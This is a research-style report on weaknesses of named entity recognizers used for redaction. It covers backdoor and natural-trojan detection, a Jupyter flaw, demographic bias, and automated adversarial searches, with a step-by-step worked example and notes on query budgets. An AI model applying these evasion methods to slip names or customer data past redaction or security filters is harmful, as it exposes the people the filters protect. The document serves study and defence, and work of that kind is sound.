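The Saisiyat suffix can have the same effect on a text as a planted trigger. A planted trigger works because it was repeatedly paired with a false answer in the training data, while the suffix, if Calix and Ben-Joseph are right, works because it hardly ever appeared there.

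If a backdoor was planted, it makes sense for a company to ask who supplied the model and who could have changed the training data. A company that investigated the suffix this way would find no culprit and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Buying a recognizer from another supplier wouldn't necessarily help either, because the new one could also be based on XLM-RoBERTa.

The two main detection methods in TrojAI would probably also differ in usefulness here. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, often by comparing them with those of clean models, so it could miss a weakness that the clean models share. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's errors to an input that causes them, so it could in principle find a trigger that nobody planted.

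Telling a planted weakness from an unplanted one by behaviour alone can be very difficult. Reese and colleagues say that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and that many were ordinary misclassifications. Adversarial examples caused similar confusion, so the testers tried to make their models resistant to them. Otherwise, a detector might have found a real weakness and been marked wrong because nobody had planted it.

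Reese and colleagues call weaknesses that nobody planted "natural trojans". These come from patterns in untampered training data. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass. The term fits "son" quite well, since the recognizer seems to have learned a shortcut from English surnames. It fits the Saisiyat suffix less well, because that looks more like a gap in what the model learned. Chadda and colleagues, some of whom worked at IQT Labs, later described the finding as part of the model's attack surface, which is more accurate than calling it a "backdoor".

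### A flaw in Jupyter

The audit also covered more conventional security. There was no finished product to attack, so Ryan Ashley, a software engineer on the team, targeted Jupyter Notebook, a program that people who work with RoBERTa would probably use. It lets data scientists write and run code in a web browser. IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*, a case study with the same main title as Fischer's interview, describes what happened.

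On 25 April 2022, Ashley tried to reproduce a known attack from the previous year, which used cross-site scripting (running malicious code in someone's browser through a page the browser trusts). While trying to understand why the attack didn't work properly, Ashley noticed that a request could change files if it included an access token, a kind of password that Jupyter generates and stored as plain text in a hidden file.

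Jupyter left hidden files out of its lists, but anyone with access could still retrieve one by requesting it by name, and the name could be guessed. Within about three days, Ashley had combined this flaw with the older attack and taken control of a test system. It later emerged that Ashley had been running the older attack incorrectly. If it had worked the first time, the new flaw would have gone unnoticed.

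Ashley spent a week confirming the problem and then reported it privately to Jupyter's developers, who found that the related program Jupyter Server had the same flaw. IQT Labs normally waits 60 to 90 days before disclosing a flaw so that developers have time to fix it. Ashley traced the cause and wrote the fix with the developers' advice. Jupyter had been checking whether a folder was hidden before listing its contents, but not before opening a file inside it. The new version checks in both cases. The whole process took seven weeks.

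The danger depended on how people had set up the software. NVD's *CVE-2022-29238*, the US National Vulnerability Database entry for Jupyter Notebook, rates the impact as relatively low because an attacker needed to be logged in. Version 6.4.12 fixed this flaw. The flaw in Jupyter Server was more serious. According to GCVE's *CVE-2022-29241* (2022), malicious code in a logged-in user's browser could obtain the access token if the server was running from a folder that contained the user's home directory. Version 1.17.1 fixed this. Chainguard's *CVE-2022-29241* rates the server flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10, while OSV's *GHSA-v7vq-3x77-87vg* (2022) rates the notebook flaw 4.3.

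Neither flaw makes a recognizer miss a name. But an intruder who can change files on a developer's computer may be able to plant a real backdoor by altering the training data or the model.

### How easily the audit could have found nothing

Finding the suffix was also partly luck. Fischer notes that the team went through more than a dozen languages before one failed, and that the world has over 7,000. If 5% of languages (about 350) would fail the four-fifths test, an auditor who picked 12 at random would have a 54% chance of seeing no failures (0.95^12). If only 1% would fail, that chance rises to 89%. The team's real chance of finding a failure was probably lower than these figures imply, because it began with widely spoken languages, which a model is most likely to handle well.

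If the team had stopped after Amis, it could have honestly reported finding no significant bias while missing the weakness. A pass on a dozen languages is therefore good news for speakers of those languages, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker could find.

The audit is also limited by the use it assumed. The team fed novels directly into a recognizer. A real product might clean the text first, combine the recognizer with a list of names, or send doubtful cases to a person. Any of these steps could stop the suffix from working, or could introduce other weaknesses that the audit could not have found. Andrea Brennen, who led IQT Labs' first audit, compared judging the ethics of a model without a use to judging the ethics of a hammer, and told Fischer that the team would probably focus on complete tools in future.

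Testing one language after another made sense while the team was looking for bias. Once it suspected the spelling instead, it no longer needed to find speakers or lists of names, because a computer could test all of the about 250,000 subwords in XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary.

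## Does a recognizer use the sentence or the spelling of the name?

The Saisiyat suffix showed that the spelling of a name can decide whether a recognizer finds it, but the sentence should matter too. In "My name is ___", the missing word must be a person's name, whether it is "Emily", "Houston" or "In", an Asian given name that is also an English preposition. A recognizer that used only the sentence would get all three right, while one that used only the spelling would probably find "Emily", label "Houston" as a city and ignore "In".

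Recognizers use both the form of a name and its context, the words around it. The form includes capital letters, familiar endings such as the "-ov" in Romanov, and whether the name appeared in training. Sometimes only the form helps, as in "James won the league", where a person or a club would fit equally well.

### Why training rewards familiar names

Training adjusts a recognizer to make fewer errors on labelled examples. If "Clinton" is a person's name every time it appears in them, its spelling always predicts the right label, while the surrounding words vary. Once the recognizer labels the examples correctly from spelling, few errors remain to push it towards using the context.

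The usual tests don't penalize a recognizer for relying on the name itself, because they reuse many names from the training data. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, found that 64.6% of the entity words in the CoNLL-2003 test also appeared in its training data. They also measured how well a recognizer does with only the name or only the rest of the sentence. The table gives F1, counted by word, for recognizers trained on CoNLL-2003 news stories.

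| What the system uses | News stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup table of words from the training data | 67.7 | 39.8 |
| Context only | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| Name and context together | 91.0 | 63.6 |

The lookup table, which gives each word its most frequent label from training, beat a neural network that used the rest of the sentence. All three systems did much worse on Wikipedia, where fewer of the names had appeared in training.

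Relying on a name's spelling is often sensible, because the context may not reveal the type. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 cases that the context-only system had got wrong, hid the word and asked people to guess its type. The most common guess was right in only 23.5% of cases. Relying on spelling is a weakness when the context does settle the type and the recognizer ignores it.

For *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues collected 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which a name looks like one type of entity but the context shows it is another. An example is "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", where Obama is a Japanese city. Their best recognizer, a version of BERT, had an F1 of 75.6 on these sentences and 98.5 on control sentences that used the same names in the expected sense. Three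 recognizers with an older design scored between 28 and 38, although all of them scored about 92 or 93 on ordinary news. The sentences are deliberately hard, because the team kept only those that another recognizer had confidently got wrong. The scores therefore don't measure how often a name's form and context conflict in ordinary text.

### How RockNER changes the names and the context

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) automated a test of this question in *RockNER*. Their program rewrites the OntoNotes test set in two ways and measures how each affects the recognizers of the time.

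To change the names, the program links each entity to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things, and looks up the entry's class. Beijing, for example, is a "big city". The program then picks another member of the class at random, such as Bari in Italy. For people, it combines first, middle and last names from Wikidata. It produced 279,290 possible replacements from 7,433 original entities.

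To change the context, the program hides up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and has BERT fill the gaps. It uses the suggestions BERT ranks between 100th and 200th in likelihood, which should still fit the grammar but make the sentence less typical. It produces several versions of each sentence and chooses one that lowers the score of the weakest recognizer in the study.

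The table shows the F1 of all six recognizers.

| Recognizer | Original text | Names changed | Context changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF (no pre-trained language model) | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

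New names lowered the score of RoBERTa-CRF, the best of the six recognizers, by 29.0 points, new context words lowered it by 5.2, and both together lowered it by 33.9. The combined drop is almost the sum of the other two because the two changes mostly cause errors on different entities. Of all the entities that the recognizer got wrong after either change alone, it got only about 4% wrong in both cases.

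Lin and colleagues conclude that recognizers tend to memorize names instead of reasoning from context. That is probably right, but their comparison exaggerates the tendency. RockNER replaced 93% of the entities but changed only about two context words per sentence, so most of the clues in the sentence remained.

The replacement names are also harder than a random sample. According to a footnote, Lin and colleagues kept only names that the recognizers got wrong when the name was the whole sentence. The drop to 58.5 is therefore a poor estimate of how a recognizer handles a typical unfamiliar name, but a better guide to what an attacker could achieve by testing names first. A program that searched for the worst replacement in each sentence could lower the score further.

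### Most of the errors are wrong types

The F1 scores understate how useful the recognizer is for redaction, because they penalize a wrong label as much as a complete miss. Lin and colleagues break down RoBERTa-CRF's results for replaced and unreplaced entities.

| Result | Replaced entities | Unreplaced entities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63% | 86% |
| Right type, wrong boundary | 9% | 2% |
| Wrong type | 17% | 5% |
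| Not found at all | 11% | 7% |

The second column appears to cover only the 494 entities that RockNER did not change, so it is a rough baseline. Even so, the share of entities missed completely rose by four percentage points, while the share given the wrong type rose by about 13.

The largest single increase was in confusion between political places, such as cities and countries, and natural ones, such as mountains and rivers. This hardly matters to a tool that blacks out every place name. Other errors could matter more:

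- The recognizer labelled "Beijing Tiyu Guangbo", a radio station, as a person, although the sentence introduced somebody as "a host of" it.
- In "Jim Henson Company Lot", the name of a site, it marked only "Jim Henson Company" and called it an organization.
- It marked "Danish" in "Danish Realm" as a nationality and left out the second word.

A phishing detector that looks up only names tagged as organizations would never check the radio station's name, but a redaction tool that masks every entity type would still hide it.

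### Whose names do recognizers miss?

If a recognizer depends on familiar spellings, it should do worse on names that were rare in its training data, and those names are more common in some groups than in others. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the names in existing texts with names of other national origins, much as IQT Labs later did with novels. Performance varied widely even though the rest of each sentence stayed the same.

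*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Mishra, He and Belli, 2020) did the same with 123 first names in eight groups: Black, Hispanic, Muslim and White names, each split into female and male. It put every combination of three names into sentences such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash". Stanford's CoreNLP recognized 97% of the White women's names and 79% of the Black women's. The larger of two spaCy models recognized 96% of the White women's names and 78% of the Black men's. A recognizer that built up words from their letters had smaller gaps between White and other names, but its accuracy still ranged from 81% for Muslim women's names to 93% for Muslim men's.

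Training data explains part of this. The White men's names on the list appear 148 times in the CoNLL-2003 training data, and the Black women's names don't appear at all. But one recognizer trained on this data found 97% of the White women's names, which appear only 17 times, and 79% of the Hispanic men's names, which appear 89 times. It also used word representations learned from a huge collection of web pages, so the CoNLL-2003 data wasn't its only source of information about a name. Some names, such as Santiago, are also place names.

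Capital letters are another part of a name's form. When Mishra and colleagues put the sentences in lower case, CoreNLP's accuracy on White women's names fell from 97% to 6%.

*Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested redaction products that companies use: Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's Data Loss Prevention service, and Microsoft's open-source Presidio with a RoBERTa recognizer. The researchers inserted more than 4,000 names into 32 templates from real customer-service chats and measured how often each product missed the name. One comparison matched Asian and Pacific Islander names with White names that were about equally common in the US. Another used names from New York City birth records without matching them by how common they were.

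| Names | Amazon misses | Google misses | Presidio misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander, matched | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| White, matched | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Black girls, New York | 30.1% | 62.8% | 34.7% |
| White boys, New York | 28.2% | 25.2% | 27.4% |

Presidio's gap between the two matched groups was not statistically significant. The pattern also varied between products. In a third sample, Amazon missed slightly fewer Black names than White ones and did worst on Hispanic names.

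Rarity in the population can't explain Google's gap, because the matched names were equally common. Length explains some of it, since many of the names missed most often had two letters, such as "My", "Do" and "So". Double meanings also matter. The products missed 42% of given names that are also ordinary English words or place names, compared with 24% of the rest. Neither factor accounts for the whole difference. The products missed Black names with a second meaning especially often, and missed "Blessing" far more often than "Joy".

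The same study is good evidence that context has some effect. The average miss rate ranged from 6% in the easiest template to 100% in the hardest. The products also did much better on the full names of members of Congress, missing 7% to 13% on average, probably because a second name gives the recognizer more information.

### How an attacker can use the gaps

Unequal recall is unfair to the people whose names the tool misses more often. If Google's tool performed on real records as it did on the matched names, it would leave 512 of every 1,000 Asian and Pacific Islander names readable, compared with 186 of every 1,000 White names. An Asian or Pacific Islander customer would then be nearly three times as likely as a White one to be exposed to a fraudster who searched the redacted files.

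Someone who controls the text can also exploit these gaps. An employee smuggling customer data past a filter could refer to each customer by an agreed alias, and a fraudster can choose the name of an invented person or company. Published miss rates show which kinds of name to try. Even if a recognizer does well on a group of names overall, an attacker can use the individual names it misses, so an auditor should check results for individual names as well as group averages.

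### Other languages and newer models

Most of these tests use English. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024) tested XLM-RoBERTa and a multilingual version of BERT on 13 pairs of languages, each matching a language that has plenty of labelled text with one that has less, such as French and Breton. In the test text, they replaced names that also occurred in the training text with names of the same type that didn't. Separately, they replaced familiar context words with unfamiliar ones that the model represented as similar.

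When a recognizer was trained on the test language, new names lowered its F1 by about 10 points on average, new context words by about 7, and both together by about 17. Context therefore looks much more important here than it does in RockNER. In Persian, changing the context lowered multilingual BERT's F1 by 29.5 points, while changing the names lowered it by only 3.8. Bad substitutions probably caused some of that loss. A Persian speaker who checked the supposedly similar words found that many merely rhymed or shared part of their spelling, such as the words for "brand" and "evil".

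Recognizers trained on the other language of the pair lost only about 4 points when both names and context changed, but they started from lower scores and had fewer familiar names to lose. Manafi and Krishnaswamy found that changing the names hurt performance more when the training and test data shared more names. Similarly, *Analysing Cross-Lingual Transfer in Low-Resourced African Named Entity Recognition* (2023) reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between two datasets' entity overlap and how well a recognizer transfers from one to the other.

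Large language models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Padārtha* (2026), a test on classical Sanskrit, found that every model did far better on names from the training data than on new ones. The gap was largest for models trained specifically for the task, while Google's Gemini still found between 55.6% and 67.2% of the new names. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) replaced the usual type labels with arbitrary symbols and concluded that large language models do not depend on memorized pairs of names and labels. This is good evidence that they aren't just reproducing memorized answers to a well-known test, but they could still favor names that look familiar.

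In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested that preference more directly. They collected about 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organization, a mineral, a bacterium or a medical syndrome. One is the surname Adomite, which resembles "adamite", the name of a mineral. They put the names into pairs of short sentences that could be about either a person or a thing.

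Flair, the only conventional recognizer in the test, found 83% of these names, compared with 97% of popular American first names. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 72% overall but only 12% of those that resembled minerals. The newer Gemini 3.0 models found 92% to 93%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since volunteers who saw a selection of the harder names recognized only about two thirds of them as people. Such names would appeal to an attacker because they are spelled correctly, so a spelling checker that changed them would damage real people's names.

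### How much does training on other names help?

The obvious defence is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples so that the recognizer trains on more varied names. Lin and colleagues tried three versions on RoBERTa-CRF. Entity switching replaces a name with another of the same type from elsewhere in the training data. Random masking replaces a name's letters with random ones and keeps the capitals. Mixing up joins the first half of one sentence to the second half of another at a point where both have a name of the same type.

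| Training | Original text | Names changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
| Entity switching | 91.4 | 64.7 | 59.1 |
| Random masking | 92.6 | 66.3 | 60.0 |
| Mixing up | 92.0 | 61.1 | 56.5 |

Random masking did best, but it recovered only 2.9 of the 29.0 points lost to new names, and 1.5 of the 33.9 lost when the context also changed. Entity switching may have helped so little because it only rearranges names the recognizer has already seen.

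New names can help much more. In *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023) tested nine tools that remove names from medical records. On average, the tools recognized rare White names better than more common Asian ones. The researchers then retrained two of them on clinical notes, using either 160 diverse names or 160 popular ones, and tested them on names that were in neither list.

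Training with diverse names raised spaCy's recall from 0.623 to 0.950. Training with popular names raised it to only 0.737, so most of the gain came from the variety of names and the rest from training on clinical text. The other tool, NeuroNER, started at 0.953 and rose to 0.978 with diverse names, but fell to 0.865 with popular ones, as one would expect if it had started to memorize that narrower set of names.

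These results are much better than RockNER's, but the test was also easier. The new names came from the same demographic lists as the training names, and nobody had picked out the ones that recognizers got wrong. Retraining will probably help most with the kinds of name a company thinks to include.

Another approach is to make the spelling of a name less useful during training, so that the recognizer has to learn more from the context. Ghaddar and colleagues hid some names completely, added misleading noise to the internal representation of others, and froze the lower half of BERT to preserve what it had already learned about context. Together, these changes raised F1 on their difficult sentences from 75.6 to 89.7, with no significant loss on ordinary news. This removed more than half of the shortfall and needed no new names.

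Neither approach helps much when the sentence contains no clues about the name. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, two of the hardest documents contained long medication histories with names scattered among the drugs and doses. If the name is also unfamiliar, the recognizer has almost no evidence that it is a name. A hospital already knows the names of its patients and staff, so it can avoid this problem by searching each record for them.

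## How do automated attacks find a wording that fails?

Retraining on more varied names still leaves some failures, and an attacker who can query the recognizer can use a program to search for them. The program changes a sentence, checks how the recognizer labels it and keeps the changes that help cause a mistake, so the attacker doesn't need to know why the recognizer makes mistakes.

### The search as an optimization problem

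Take a sentence x containing an entity whose correct label is y. The attacker wants a changed sentence x′ in which the recognizer gives that entity a different label. One way to write the problem is:

minimize m(x′) = s(x′, y) − max over k ≠ y of s(x′, k)

subject to three limits:

- the correct label of the entity in x′ is still y
- similarity(x, x′) ≥ ε
- fluency(x′) ≥ φ

Here s(x′, k) is the recognizer's score for label k, so m is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The attack succeeds when m falls below zero. The attacker chooses ε and φ, and may also limit the number of changed words.

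*SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) adapts attacks on text classifiers to named entity recognizers by scoring each word in a sentence's entities and averaging the scores. A word scores 1 − p while its label is right, where p is the recognizer's confidence in that label, and 1 once the label is wrong. Words outside the entities are not scored, so the attack does not target errors in which the recognizer labels those words as entities.

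Recognizers are harder to attack than classifiers because the attack must leave the correct labels unchanged. A negative film review stays negative when an actor's name changes, so someone attacking a classifier can usually assume that the right answer is still the same. A recognizer has a right answer for every token, and changing one word can change those answers. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) gives the example of "Wilson", which is a company when the sentence mentions "rackets" but a person when "guidance" replaces that word. A recognizer that changes its label to "person" is then correct, but a program that doesn't check for this would record a successful attack.

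*Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023) calls this problem "label shift". In one of its examples, an attack program replaced "Sydney" with "soccer" and counted the attack as a success because the model no longer found a place name.

### One search, step by step

Suppose a company called Marlow shares its name with an English town. In the sentence "Shareholders of Marlow approved the takeover yesterday," the recognizer gives "Marlow" a score of 4.0 for organization and 2.5 for place. All scores in this example are invented.

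**Rank the words.** The program deletes each context word in turn and sees how the scores change. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, define the importance of a word w as:

I(w) = [s(x, y) − s(x without w, y)] + [s(x without w, z) − s(x, z)]

where z is the wrong label that wins after the deletion. If the correct label still wins, they leave out the second bracket. The program skips very common words such as "of" and "the".

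| Deleted word | Organization score | Place score | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 |
| takeover | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| approved | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| yesterday | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

**Propose replacements.** For "Shareholders", a list of synonyms might offer "Investors", "Stockholders" and "Shareholding". A language model that fills the gap might add "Residents".

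**The attack filters the candidate words.** The filter should remove "shareholding" because it doesn't fit the grammar. It should also remove "residents" because it suggests Marlow is a town, but the word fits the sentence well enough that an automatic filter could let it through. We'll assume the filter catches both.

The program queries the recognizer with each word. "Investors" scores 3.6 for organization and 2.5 for place, while "Stockholders" scores 2.9 and 2.7. Neither changes the label, but "Stockholders" cuts organization's lead over place from the original 1.5 to 0.2, so the program keeps it.

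**Repeat or stop.** The program moves on to "takeover" and tries "acquisition" and "buyout". With "buyout" the scores are 2.5 for organization and 2.8 for place, so the recognizer labels Marlow as a place and the search ends. The search would also end if the program ran out of words or queries.

The new sentence, "Stockholders of Marlow approved the buyout yesterday," means the same as the old one. The search took nine queries: one for the original, four for the ranking and two for each replaced word. Because the program takes the best replacement for each word and never revisits earlier choices, it can miss a combination that works. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the sentence is safe.

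### Three studies of older recognizers

Dirkson and colleagues ran this kind of search on recognizers built from BERT. They used about 500 sentences from each of four collections, two general and two biomedical, and attacked only the entities that the recognizer had labelled correctly. The context attack replaced words around the entity with synonyms, while the entity attack replaced the entity itself with another of the same type.

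| Text | Context attack: whole entity wrong | Context attack: entity partly wrong | Context words changed | Entity attack: entity wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 36.3% | 51.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| WNUT-17 (online discussions) | 42.2% | 51.6% | 13.2% | 89.5% |
| NCBI (diseases) | 20.2% | 29.3% | 12.4% | 99.2% |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 38.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% | 99.4% |

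On the two general collections, replacing one word was enough in over 75% of the cases where the context attack worked at least partly. The replaced word was usually one or two places from the entity and was often a verb. Rare synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", worked well.

The entity attack's success rates are very high, but the program could try up to 50 random replacements for each entity and needed only one to fail. If each replacement had an independent 7% chance of failing, 50 tries would find a failure for about 97% of entities. As with RockNER, the result is a poor guide to how often typical new names fail, but it means that someone who can choose a name will almost certainly find one that the model gets wrong.

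Someone hiding a particular real person needs the context attack, which often makes the recognizer give the entity the wrong type. On the news stories, 47.4% of the complete successes made the recognizer miss the entity, and the rest changed its type. A redaction tool that masks every type would still mask the mislabeled entities, but it would completely miss about 17% of all the entities attacked. It would also leave words visible in some of the entities that the recognizer got partly wrong.

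Yang and colleagues' attack copies the first or last word of an entity and inserts it elsewhere in the sentence, a short distance from any real entity. In one example, an extra "Fischer" at the start of a sentence made the recognizer miss "Paul Fischer" later on. The attack succeeded on 55% to 73% of English sentences and 85% to 93% of Chinese ones, against BERT and the newer models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and MacBERT.

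However, the program counts two things as success. One is a change in the labels of other words, as with Paul Fischer. The other is a change in the inserted word's own label when the program hides the original entity. The second change isn't clearly an error, since a person might also use "Paul Fischer" to tell that a stray "Fischer" is a surname. On English OntoNotes text, the attack succeeded on 70.0% of sentences against RoBERTa, but only 17.1% of entities supplied a word that changed the labels of other words. The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who wants to hide a name.

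Chen and colleagues compared ways to choose which context words to replace in attacks on a BERT recognizer. Replacing five words per sentence with synonyms lowered F1 by roughly 10 to 20 points. Choosing words at random and choosing them using the model's gradients (how sensitive its output is to each word) were among the most effective methods. Random choice changed the meaning more.

That seems to conflict with *Breaking BERT*, in which removing the importance ranking cut complete successes on news text from 37.3% to 9.5%. Chen and colleagues' program picked synonyms at random, which may be why choosing the right word to replace helped it less. The drop in *Breaking BERT* is also surprisingly large, since the search would eventually reach every eligible word in any order. Removing the ranking may have restricted the search in some other way.

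All three studies are now mainly of historical interest, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on current redaction models or large language models. In the most similar recent test, by Liu and colleagues, PiMRef's recognizer held up well against several older word-level attacks.

Other recent tests use edits prepared in advance. De Bourcy and colleagues tested OpenAI Privacy Filter this way. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Zafar and Nowaczyk wrote templates that imitate typos, run-on sentences and other messy writing. They object that artificial attacks change one thing at a time, while real text often has several problems at once. That is a good reason to test messy text, but prepared examples can't show what an attacker would find by continuing to search.

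In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on Wikipedia sentences with prepared edits. The most revealing edit for entity recognition replaced names and cultural terms with ones from regions probably underrepresented in training data. Surprisingly, this made entities easier to find more often than it made them harder to find. The entity attack's results on BERT may therefore be a poor guide to newer models.

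### Do people still read the sentence as intended?

The human checks in these studies are weak. Dirkson and colleagues asked four PhD students to rate grammar on a five-point scale. After context attacks on news text, one student's average rating fell from 3.51 to 3.05 and another's from 4.34 to 3.68. Nobody asked the students to label the entities, so the ratings don't show whether the attacks changed the correct labels. Dirkson and colleagues also found bad replacements, such as "paddled" for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet".

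Both Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues relied on automatic similarity scores. Yang and colleagues report scores of about 98 out of 100, but adding one nonsensical word to a 24-word sentence would probably still leave the score high.

Checking answers against other models also has limits. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a program that analyses sentence grammar and used two similar programs as references. They counted an error when the references agreed with each other but not with the target. By this measure, the target got 89.0% of the altered sentences wrong, but it also got 40.7% of the originals wrong. Human annotators found errors in 72% of a sample of 50 altered sentences.

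Otmakhova and colleagues used a better method, in which annotators first rejected edits that were not fluent or did not make the intended change, then labelled the rest without seeing the original labels. For most types of edit, they accepted 70% to 90% of the examples at the first stage. GPT-4o wrote those edits, so edits made with the older synonym lists would probably be accepted less often.

Some attackers need fluent text more than others. A phisher needs the message to look professional, while an employee smuggling out customer data only needs the recipient to understand it.

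### Queries and transfer

The search in *Breaking BERT* tries at most 50 synonyms per word. A sentence with ten replaceable words therefore takes at most 511 queries: one for the original, ten to rank the words and 500 to test replacements. Simoncini and Spanakis allowed 512 queries and two minutes per sentence. Within those limits, BERT-Attack, a word-replacement method, made a BERT recognizer mislabel at least one entity in 44% of news sentences, changing 22% of the words in the successful cases.

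Attacks on classifiers need a similar number of queries. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), three methods averaged 27, 123 and 218 queries per text against a BERT model that sorts news by topic. Many of the changes replaced proper nouns. To do the same, an attack on a recognizer must check whether the new word is still a name of the same type.

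An attack needs fewer queries when it has better information about the model. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, used gradients to choose which words to change and tested at most ten new sentences for each original. They succeeded on 36% of news sentences by changing one word and on 54% by changing up to three. But calculating gradients requires access to the model's weights.

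Dirkson and colleagues' attack needs the recognizer's scores, although they call it black-box. Many products return only the finished text, or nothing at all. Yang and colleagues' method would work with less access because it needs only the labels. A company could also notice the hundreds of nearly identical messages sent during a search, but an attacker with a copy of the model can run the whole search in private.

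An attacker without a copy of the target recognizer could search for a wording that fools a substitute and hope that it also fools the target. None of the three studies tested whether sentences that defeated one recognizer also defeated another. RockNER gives some indirect evidence, because the context changes selected to fool its weakest recognizer also lowered the F1 of the other five by about five points. Unselected changes would probably have caused some of that drop too.

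### Adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels. Simoncini and Spanakis trained a BERT recognizer on 5,000 news sentences, retrained it with altered sentences added, and attacked it again. DeepWordBug, the second attack in the table, changes characters and could alter the names themselves.

| Attack | Altered sentences added | Sentences with an entity wrong | F1 under attack |
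|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (words) | 0 | 20% | 89 |
| BERT-Attack (words) | 1,000 | 12% | 94 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 0 | 89% | 51 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 2,000 | 82% | 79 |

Training against DeepWordBug raised F1 under attack by 28 points, while F1 on ordinary news stayed at about 90. The attack still succeeded on 82% of sentences. The retrained recognizer made fewer errors per sentence, but that helps little if the attacker needs to hide only one name.

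Jin and colleagues report that adversarial training raised F1 under attack by about 8 points on CoNLL-2003 and 18 on OntoNotes. Yang and colleagues had worse results on English text, where retraining reduced their attack's success from 73.2% to 68.6% but lowered ordinary F1 from 89.2 to 75.4. Their claim that the method did no substantial damage to F1 is true only of their Chinese results. Randomly hiding the first and last words of entities during training worked better in English, reducing the attack's success to 63.7% with an F1 of 88.8, but the same setting made the Chinese recognizer slightly more vulnerable.

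A defence that works against one attack may not work against another. *AdaptDel* (2025) reports that text classifiers trained with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, remained vulnerable to some word-replacement attacks.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. If S(x) is the set of all sentences that the allowed replacements can produce from x, a certificate guarantees that:

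f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

where f is the model's answer. With ten replaceable words and eight synonyms for each, S(x) contains 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sentences. A certificate covers all of them, including combinations that a step-by-step search would miss. It doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, obtain such a guarantee by limiting how far each of a model's scores can move:

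|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Here δ is the change in the numbers that represent the words, M limits the slope of the score, and T limits its curvature. Training keeps both limits small. If the correct label leads by 2.0 and no score can move by more than 0.8, the lead stays at 0.4 or more and the answer can't change. If scores could move by 1.1, the answer would not be certified, though there might still be no successful attack.

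The paper reports up to 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but its experiments measure accuracy under three particular attacks, not the share of texts proven robust. The 90.7% is for a model that sorts questions by topic, and it counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy on unaltered text was 63.3%, so about 57% of all texts would be classified correctly under attack. The same calculation gives about 49% for the previous method, which scored 67.3% under attack and 72.8% on unaltered text. Across all texts, the improvement is about 8 points instead of 23.4.

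S-GBT doesn't yet extend to recognizers. Bouri and colleagues derive it for two older kinds of neural network, not for models like BERT, and use it to give each text a single label. One version calculates the limits only at the last step of reading in each direction, while a recognizer has to label every token. It also can't handle added or deleted words, so S-GBT wouldn't cover Yang and colleagues' attack.

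Randomized smoothing is more promising because it needs only a model's outputs. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a limited change to the original text can't change the result. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used random synonyms to certify BERT classifiers. *Text-CRS* (2023) adds insertion, deletion and reordering, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, but both still certify a single label for a whole text.

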